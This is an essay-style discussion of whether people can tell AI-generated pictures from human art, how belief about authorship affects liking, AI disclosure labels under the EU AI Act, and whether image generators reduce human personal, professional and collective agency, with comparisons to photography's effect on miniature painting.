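Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made a picture. In autumn 2024 the blog *Astral Codex Ten* ran an online test with 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by image generators. The pictures ranged from Renaissance-style paintings to digital art, and the organizer removed generated ones with obvious faults such as malformed hands. The median score among the 11,123 participants was 60%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. On average, participants attributed 63% of the human artists' pictures and 42% of the generated ones to humans.

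In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed the answers of 9,152 people who had judged whether a human made a picture and later named that picture their favorite. These people said a human had made their favorite 76.6% of the time, while others said so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time.

This gap could have arisen because some people call most pictures human, or because popular pictures look human to everyone. To remove both possibilities, Chen and colleagues fitted this equation:

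$$\text{JudgedHuman}_{ij}=\beta\,\text{Favorite}_{ij}+\alpha_i+\gamma_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

*α_i* accounts for how readily person *i* calls pictures human, *γ_j* accounts for how human picture *j* looks to people in general, and *ε_ij* is the unexplained remainder. The estimate for *β* is 22.1 percentage points. If the other terms give someone a 60% chance of calling a picture human, the chance is about 82% when that picture is her favorite.

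The difference was almost the same for generated favorites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), so people's ability to recognize good human art can't fully explain it. It was positive for all 50 pictures. Even *Ancient Gate*, a generated picture that few people mistook for human work, seemed human to 22% of the people who liked it best and 9% of everyone else. People who had mainly looked for small errors, such as wrong fingers, showed the effect as strongly as people who took good or creative art to be human. So did people who described themselves as art experts, although they were better at the test. The effect was much smaller, about 7 points, among people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, but there were only 63 of them.

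People who disliked AI art often still liked generated pictures. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a generated picture as their favorite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it. Among those with the highest opinion, 60% chose a generated favorite, and 56% of them believed a person had made it.

The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take a test, and the organizer had picked the pictures to be difficult. The results may not apply to a random selection of people or pictures.

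### Whether belief or liking comes first

Chen and colleagues discuss two main explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, as the label experiments suggest. Or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it, reasoning that if a picture moves them, its maker must have had something to express.

Either explanation can account for the same answers. Suppose 100 people see a picture and 50 of them think a person made it. Twenty people choose it as their favorite, and 15 of those 20 think a person made it.

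- If belief came first, 30% of the people who thought it was human (15 of 50) came to love it, and only 10% of the others (5 of 50).
- If liking came first, 75% of the people who loved it (15 of 20) concluded that it was human, and only 44% of the others (35 of 80).

The counts are identical, so they can't show which explanation is true. In the real test, people named a favorite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen from those they already believed were made by humans. But their feelings about a picture may also have influenced their judgment of who made it when they first saw it.

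Some results favor one explanation, but none is decisive. The effect was strongest, at 24.8 points, among people with the lowest opinion of AI art. This fits the idea that belief affects liking, since these people presumably care most about who made a picture. But the effect was still 16.6 points among people with the highest opinion of AI art. They have less reason to enjoy a picture more because a person made it, although some may still value human work.

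Asking people to rate a work before they guess who made it doesn't establish that the rating influenced the guess. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT, before guessing who wrote each one. With each extra point on a seven-point quality scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human. But they could have suspected that a poem was human while reading it, before giving any rating. Judging authorship by quality would also have misled these readers, who rated the ChatGPT poems 5.30 on average and the human poems 4.18.

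People may also want their answers to fit together, so that calling a picture human makes them more willing to call it their favorite, or the reverse. Or something else, such as a feeling that somebody planned the picture, may affect both answers. One participant thought an abstract picture seemed "too purposeful to be an AI". If this feeling is common, many viewers already imagine a likely author, as hypothetical intentionalists recommend, and do so for generated pictures too.

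Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two main explanations. Researchers would give people pleasure unrelated to the picture, for instance by playing pleasant music, and then remind some of them that the music might be affecting their mood. If people treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking it's human. If belief drives liking, the reminder should make little difference. The researchers would also have to check that the reminder didn't affect people's beliefs in some other way.

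### What disclosure labels can and can't tell viewers

Labels would correct many false beliefs about who made a picture. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 43% of the favorite pictures they believed were human-made were AI-generated. A label might also reduce their enjoyment. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing its origin, then lowered their ratings after learning that AI had made it. Even so, people who value a picture partly as communication from one person to another have reason to want this information. But sellers have a reason to leave the label off unless the law or the platform requires it, because it can lower a picture's perceived value.

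The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generators to mark the output in a way that software can detect, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (a picture that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic) has to disclose that it's artificial. If the picture is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work, the disclosure mustn't interfere with people's enjoyment of the work. The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to comply with the marking requirement.

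A painterly cover with an invented lighthouse is probably not a deepfake. Under these rules, the original file should carry a mark that software can read, but the publisher probably doesn't have to tell readers anything.

Incomplete labeling can also mislead people about the pictures without labels. Suppose a bookshop has 100 covers, 40 of them generated, and 30 of the generated ones carry a label. Of the 70 covers without a label, 60 are human-made, or 86%, compared with 60% of all the covers. Readers would be right to trust the unlabeled covers more, but they would also be more likely to mistake the 10 unlabeled generated ones for human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on warning labels that found a similar increase in the credibility of unlabeled items, even after the researchers had explained the labeling policy.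 It also notes that the wording, placement and look of an AI label affect what people think it means.

Most labels also give too little information to help viewers interpret a picture. "Made with AI" could describe a cover that someone generated from one prompt, or one on which the illustrator chose the single chair, painted the table and generated only the sky. In one of Horton and colleagues' experiments, people valued works described as collaborations between a person and AI more than AI-made works but less than human ones. With a credit such as "Painting by the illustrator, sky generated", readers would know which parts they can ask her about.

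## Whether this is a loss of human agency

An illustrator who generates the sky on one cover may save an afternoon, while a publisher uses the same software to avoid hiring her for the next one. Whether she has lost agency depends on which kind of agency we mean:

- **Personal agency** is the ability to make the pictures one wants to make.
- **Professional agency** is artists' ability to earn a living from pictures and to turn down work, tools or terms they don't want.
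- **Collective agency** is people's ability to steer their visual culture together, for instance by deciding what goes on the walls of a town's station.

The same change can increase a person's personal agency and reduce their professional agency. Suppose arthritis limits an illustrator to about an hour of drawing a day, and she has wanted to make a picture book for ten years. With a generator, she draws the characters herself, generates the landscapes and finishes the book in a year. Meanwhile, two publishers that used to hire her have started generating their covers, so she has to take a job she would once have declined, repairing generated pictures. The effect on collective agency can't be seen in one person's life.

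### Practice and what people can intend

One argument for a loss of personal agency starts from skill:

1. People learn what they can intend to draw partly by drawing.
2. Generators remove much of this practice.
3. So people who rely on generators will form fewer and vaguer intentions.

The first premise is plausible. A painter who has done a hundred evening skies may decide to leave the sky almost colorless so that a lit window stands out. People who have never mixed a color can admire that effect, but they are less likely to think of asking for it.

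*Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), argues that people also learn what they care about through practice. Drawing on Elijah Millgram, Nguyen says that people try out a goal, notice whether pursuing it leaves them engaged or bored, and adjust it. Nguyen first tried to climb harder and harder rocks and was miserable, then looked for elegant climbs instead and was much happier. An illustrator may similarly start by wanting to draw realistically and discover after a few years that she prefers leaving things out.

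The usual objection is that working with a generator is also practice. Film directors form precise intentions without operating the camera. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, a book about creative work, argue that execution is becoming a utility, which leaves taste and intent as the valuable part. In *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands*, five designers used OpenAI's tools to develop a brand for an energy drink, from its name to a bus-shelter poster, and said they reached ideas they thought they wouldn't have reached alone.

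But those designers were experts who also taught design. They noticed when the generator garbled the lettering or changed a red they had specified, and one eventually designed the lettering by hand. If people learn taste partly through execution, turning execution into a utility removes one way to learn it.

The damage could begin even before generators can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how people could lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover, describes "anticipatory disinvestment". People and companies stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to replace it. A student who gives up figure drawing for this reason loses the practice even if the prediction is wrong.

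The argument is convincing for a beginner who would have learned to draw but uses a generator instead, though it doesn't apply to someone who would never have practiced. "Fewer and vaguer" may also be too pessimistic, because a new tool can teach people new things to intend. Photographers don't practice brushwork, but they learn to wait for the half second before a smile. It is still unclear whether generators will teach their users anything comparable, and there is little evidence about how years of use affect what people can imagine or draw.

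### Earning a living and saying no

The argument about professional agency doesn't depend on anyone losing skill:

1. Artists have a say over their work only as far as they can afford to turn down jobs, tools and terms.
2. Generators reduce what many artists can earn while turning these things down.
3. So many artists have less say over their work.

The surveys of illustrators and the interviews with Chinese painters support the second premise, though they can't show how common the problem is. It may not appear in earnings statistics. Suppose an illustrator needs £7,500 a year from covers, and publishers offer her 20 at £500 each. She can paint 15 and refuse the five she likes least. Then the offers fall to 17 and the fee to £450. She now has to accept every offer, which raises her income by 2% to £7,650.

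The argument is that the illustrator has less control over her working life than before, which can happen through fair competition, without anyone wronging her. A skeptic can correctly point out that illustrators have always had to please clients, that nobody is entitled to customers, and that a cheaper human rival could have had the same effect, but all of this is compatible with her having lost control. Whether someone owes her anything for that loss is a separate question, which may depend on whether developers should have asked before training on her pictures.

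Another objection is that artists can organize to refuse what they couldn't afford to refuse alone. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for treating people almost as onlookers. Jedlička points to the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, and suggests that today's skilled professionals may be better able to organize than the textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812.

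Artists can also put pressure on governments. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that a British government consultation on copyright and AI received 10,112 responses through its online portal. Of these, 88% supported making developers license the works they use, and 3% supported the government's preferred plan, which would have required creators to opt out of having their works used. The consultation wasn't an opinion poll, since respondents chose to take part, but it shows that creators can mobilize in large numbers.

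Kulveit and colleagues reply that unions lose leverage when employers can use AI instead. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could hold up productions, and they bargained under a shared contract, whereas most illustrators work alone for many clients. If every cover illustrator in Britain stopped work tomorrow, some publishers would generate their covers. Artists therefore have more to gain from organizing now, while many clients still want human work, or from campaigning for laws that don't depend on their ability to strike.

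### Culture without makers

The argument about collective agency comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues, who apply it to ideas and customs as well as pictures:

1. Culture doesn't automatically serve people, because ideas and images can spread by exploiting human weaknesses as well as by being useful or good.
2. Culture has nevertheless stayed fairly responsive to people, partly because nothing could spread unless people made it, chose it and passed it on.
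3. If machines make, rank and describe most of what people see, culture will depend less on human participation.
4. So this check on culture will weaken.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this check from deliberate steering, such as criticism, teaching and moderation. In their main historical example, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to disappear when their communities failed in competition with others. An idea that machines can spread by themselves is not limited in this way.

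That version of the check matters more for ideologies than for book covers, since a picture of a lighthouse won't destroy a community, but a milder version applies to pictures too. A publisher that wanted fifty nearly identical sunlit lighthouses used to need people to paint them. Some would have suggested something else, some would have refused, and one might have added a gull with a fish in its beak. Each had a small influence on what readers saw, whereas a generator will simply produce the fifty lighthouses.

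Kulveit and colleagues suggest that, once AI systems create and select culture, things that AI can easily understand and transmit will have an advantage. If a bookshop's software recommends covers based on automatic descriptions, those descriptions will probably capture a lighthouse in a storm but may reduce the illustrator's laid table to "a table with a chair".

Kulveit and colleagues imagine a less extreme future, which they call relative disempowerment, in which human art flourishes but matters less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever but work within societies that other people dominate. They don't consider such a future obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would find it harder to correct the culture if it became harmful.

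One objection to the second premise is that human makers have been a poor safeguard, since painters and poster designers have served some terrible governments, often willingly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that cultures run by people have produced atrocities. But those governments still had to find and keep willing artists, and even a weak check like this can be worth having, especially if nothing replaces it.

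*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the more serious objection that people will still decide what succeeds as long as they have the money, even if AI produces almost everything. Some will fall for manipulative content, but they will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. The notes concede that a harmful ideology would no longer die out for lack of productive followers, but argue that consumers would still reject it.

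This objection is fairly strong for pictures, since readers can ignore a cover they dislike. But buyers can only choose from what they see. If they buy the sunlit lighthouse, the publisher learns that they preferred it to the other covers on display, but not whether they would have preferred one that nobody had thought of. Illustrators used to supply many covers that nobody else would have thought of. A generator could do this too, but only if someone wants it to.

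Jedlička objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas in reality people notice what is happening to them and push back. Art sites provide some support for this. DeviantArt reversed its default on training within two days of launching its generator, and Pixiv restricted mass uploads of generated work. But the pushback worked because it had not yet weakened, as both sites were responding to communities still full of people who made pictures.

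Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of influence might be good, noting that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. The comparison works if illustrators are losing influence to millions of people who can now make their own pictures. It works less well if the influence is passing to automatic rankings, because the aristocracy's power went to other people.

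### When a score replaces a taste

Consumers can keep culture responsive only if what they demand reflects what suits them. Nguyen's idea of value capture describes one way this can fail. It happens when:

1. a person or group has rich values, or is still working them out,
2. their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number, and
3. they let that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances.

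Nguyen describes two travelers in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because going wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Groups can also let a measure drive their choices. The United Nations published its ranking of countries by quality of life with a long report on how oversimplified the ranking was, but governments largely ignored the report and tried to climb the ranking.

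Guo and colleagues call the reduction of beauty to a single reward score a classic case of value capture. The term fits people better than software, because a generator had no rich values to begin with. It would apply to developers who set out to make beautiful pictures and now only try to raise the score. It would also apply to a publisher that still says it wants covers true to its novels but always approves whichever one gets the most clicks in a test. Nguyen calls the publisher's case application capture, since the publisher describes its values as before but applies them differently. A publisher that looks at the clicks but sometimes chooses a different cover is only using them as a convenient measure.

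Guo and colleagues also suggest that users adapt their taste to the generator, which they call "reversed alignment". It's a reasonable worry, but their experiments tested generators and reward models and didn't measure whether anyone's taste changed.

The obvious objection is that people have always got their tastes from others. Nguyen agrees that parents, teachers and friends give us our first values, but says we normally adjust them afterwards. A friend who introduced Nguyen to jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, Nguyen still loved it exactly as she did. Someone who first learns to like lighthouses from a generator's sunlit default could develop that taste too, by growing bored with the default and asking for something else.

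Nguyen thinks value capture has a drawback even when people choose these scores freely, because a standard value rarely fits a particular person or place very well. A market could therefore follow demand perfectly and still give people pictures that suit them less well than the ones they would otherwise have come to want. This answers the point about consumers, but it doesn't prove that people have lost control, since Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture also reduces autonomy.

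### The precedent of photography

People who think that agency is moving rather than disappearing often cite photography:

1. Photography took over much of the work of making likenesses.
2. Painting changed and survived, and photography became an art of its own.
3. Generators are taking over work from artists in a similar way.
4. So artists will probably find new things to do, and human agency will survive in a different form.

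The first premise is clearest for portrait miniatures, small paintings that people carried or gave away as they later did with photographs. The Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London showed more than 300 miniatures in 1830 and only 33 in 1870. Photography probably wasn't the only cause. The exhibition had over 200 miniatures by some thirty artists in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign, just before photography became public in 1839, according to *The English Miniature* (Quennell 1982). If that count is comparable to the one for 1830, the number was already falling.

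Photography affected individual miniaturists differently. Henry Collen, who had been Miniature Painter to Queen Victoria, became London's first professional user of the calotype, an early photograph on paper. Lester writes in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting* that many others had to make a living by tinting black-and-white photographs. Illustrators who now correct generated pictures have similar jobs.

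Miniature painting did recover, but slowly. The South Kensington Museum tried to revive it with a large exhibition in 1863 but failed. A new society succeeded after 1896. Its annual exhibition now has around 700 works, and a leading member may charge nearly £2,000 for a portrait. But a miniaturist who was 30 in 1863 would have been 63 when the society began, so the art form's survival was not much help to many of the people who practiced it.

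Photography changed even the miniatures that people went on painting. Buyers could still choose, but photography had influenced what they wanted. *Modern Miniature Painting*, an article from the early twentieth century, blames photography for teaching sitters to expect an obvious realism, and says that miniatures lost much of their decorative purpose as a result. *Modern Miniatures*, from 1918, complains that the form had become "largely subservient to photography".

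Other people gained a great deal from photography. *Pictorialism and Late Victorian Photography* reports that the number of photographers grew from a handful in the mid-1840s to 147 by 1857, and that families who couldn't afford a painting could get a likeness for the first time. Other painters benefited too. Abdipour (2026), in *Designing with Generative AI*, argues that photography encouraged artists such as Monet and Munch to explore what cameras couldn't capture, including passing sensations, atmosphere and memory, though it wasn't the only reason.

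The comparison with photography fails in several ways. Generated pictures lack a photograph's link to a real subject, as Abdipour acknowledges. Generators are also trained on existing pictures, but nobody used painters' portraits to build the cameras that took their clients around 1850. And a photographer still had to decide where to stand and what to include, while a generator can produce a picture without a person making those choices.

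Painters could move towards imagination and mood because early cameras were bad at both. But generators can make imaginary scenes in almost any style, and if artists invent a new one, developers can train the next model on it. Defenders of the comparison with photography can answer that nobody in 1840 could have predicted Impressionism, and that artists may again find something that machines do badly. That is quite possible and gives some reason for hope, but it isn't enough to predict that they will.

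Photography and image generators also differ in who operates the machine. In the 1850s, a family that wanted a photograph needed a professional to take it, which is why Collen could change jobs. Amateurs had to wait until 1888 for the Kodak camera, which was advertised with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest." Clients could use image generators themselves almost from the start, so a publisher may not need an illustrator who has retrained as an expert in prompting.

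### People who couldn't draw

Generators have a more direct benefit for people who had pictures in mind but no way to make them:

1. Many people want to make particular pictures but lack the training, the time or the physical ability.
2. Generators let them make these pictures, or something close to them.
3. So these people have gained personal agency.

A man who can speak but can't hold a pencil because of a muscle disease might want a picture of the kitchen he grew up in, with his mother at the stove and the dog under the table. Until recently he had to find someone patient enough to draw it. Now he can describe it aloud to an image generator, see the result, say that the stove was on the left, and keep going until it looks right. He formed the intention himself, and he can carry it out when he likes without asking anyone for a favor.

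One objection is that people often don't get the picture they have in mind, as Vafa and colleagues found. But editing by instruction should help, and a rough picture of the kitchen may be worth a lot to someone who previously had none. The benefit also depends on the disability. A blind woman can request a picture but can't see whether it's right. If she relies on another model to describe it, the description may mention the stove and the dog but not that her mother looks thirty years too young.

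Some people with severe disabilities paint very well, for example by holding a brush in the mouth, but that doesn't mean everyone should have to. Learning takes years, and someone with a progressive disease may not have that long. The argument from skill doesn't count against this man either, because the generator hasn't replaced any practice he would otherwise have done.

For people who could have learned, the benefit is more mixed. *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands* notes that generators help less experienced designers produce more polished work, but that depending on them too much may hold back the designers' skills. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to AI isn't disempowering in itself, but can be if it distorts how people see the world or leads them to judgments that aren't really theirs. The man who lets the generator choose the floor tiles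 because he doesn't remember them has lost nothing, unless he starts to believe that the generated tiles are the ones he grew up with.

The most common objection is that artists are losing their livelihoods because of this new freedom. If so, one group has gained personal agency while another has lost professional agency, but his gain is still real. His gain doesn't show that developers were right to train on pictures without permission, unless a generator trained on licensed pictures would be much worse at drawing his kitchen.

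### Demand for human work

The last argument against a loss is that people will go on wanting pictures by people:

1. Many viewers value a picture more when they believe that a person made it.
2. Some of them will pay for this.
3. So artists will still be able to earn a living and have a say over their work.

The experiments with labels support the first premise, and the continuing demand for painted miniatures supports the second. Collectors still buy hand-painted portraits more than 180 years after photography made likenesses cheaper, and some bring magnifying glasses to the exhibition. Woodbridge and O'Hare expect authenticity to be among the few things people will still pay for once anyone can produce a polished picture.

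People who care whether a picture was made by a person often aren't the ones paying for it. A reader may prefer a painted cover, but the publisher chooses it, and the reader is mainly buying the novel. Demand for human work is likely to be stronger where buyers want the picture itself, such as a portrait or a print for the wall, than where it accompanies something else. Many illustrators earn their living from the second kind of work. Buyers also need a way to tell which pictures were made by people, and even a livestreamed drawing test can't reliably establish that.

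Someone who wants a picture made by a human may not want that human's ideas, as when clients pay artists to remake generated pictures. So the first two premises can be true while the conclusion is only half true. Artists with a recognizable name or style are in a better position, because a collector who commissions one usually wants to see what that artist will do.

### A city without artists or complaints

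Suppose that software generates every public picture in a city, from the murals to the posters at bus stops. Cameras record how long passers-by look at each one and whether they smile, and the software uses these reactions to generate the next pictures. The city employs no artists. Residents can draw or generate whatever they like at home. Nobody complains, and people look at the pictures a little longer every year.

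Personal agency is mostly intact, although a resident who wants to show her own picture to the whole street has nowhere to put it. Professional agency is missing, at least for public art, since nobody can earn a living from a mural or refuse to paint one. Someone who likes the city may say that this is no worse than having no lamplighters. A critic may answer that children there never see anyone painting a wall, so it's not surprising that none of them wants to.

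The two sides disagree most about collective agency. The city's defender can argue that its residents have more influence than people in other cities, where a committee of seven might choose the sculptor. In this city every glance counts, even from people who would never attend a public meeting. This is the argument about consumers from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, with attention in place of money.

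The critic replies that influence without intention isn't agency. A woman who stares at a picture of the harbor because her bus is late helps to determine next month's murals without meaning to. She is like Shepherd's batter with his eyes shut, except that she doesn't even know she is influencing the murals.

Suppose one of the murals commemorates a ferry disaster. People walk past it quickly and don't smile, so the software replaces it with a sunlit lighthouse. The city has then stopped commemorating the disaster without anyone deciding that it should. If the residents had voted to remove the mural, they would have made that decision together, even if it was a bad one. Nguyen mentions that public art can give a group a way to express its values without metrics, but in this city a metric controls the public art too.

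The defender will point out that the residents are content and could ask the council to switch the software off. On this view, they have delegated a task, like someone who lets a friend choose the restaurant. The critic will doubt that their contentment proves much, because the software's earlier pictures have shaped their taste for years. Showing the residents murals from other cities and asking whether they are still content would help test this. It would also help to know whether anyone in the city can still paint or commission a mural, because if no one can, switching the software off would leave blank walls.

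Jedlička would probably doubt that such a quiet city could exist and expect somebody to start painting walls at night. But the software could copy even an illegal mural. If passers-by stopped to look at it, the cameras would record that, and a month later there might be fifty more walls in the same style.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that power has become concentrated in a few people rather than disappeared. Somebody chose to have the cameras count smiles instead of, for instance, measuring what people still remember a week later. Whoever made that choice has more influence over the city's pictures than any painter ever had.

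Two changes to the story help show what is missing. In the first, the residents meet every spring to decide what the pictures should be about. They vote to keep the ferry memorial and to have something unsettling by the harbor, and the software carries this out. They now have collective agency, though the city still has no artists. In the second, the city hires forty painters to copy whichever generated pictures score highest. The painters are paid and make every mural by hand, but they have no say in what they paint, and the residents still haven't decided anything together.
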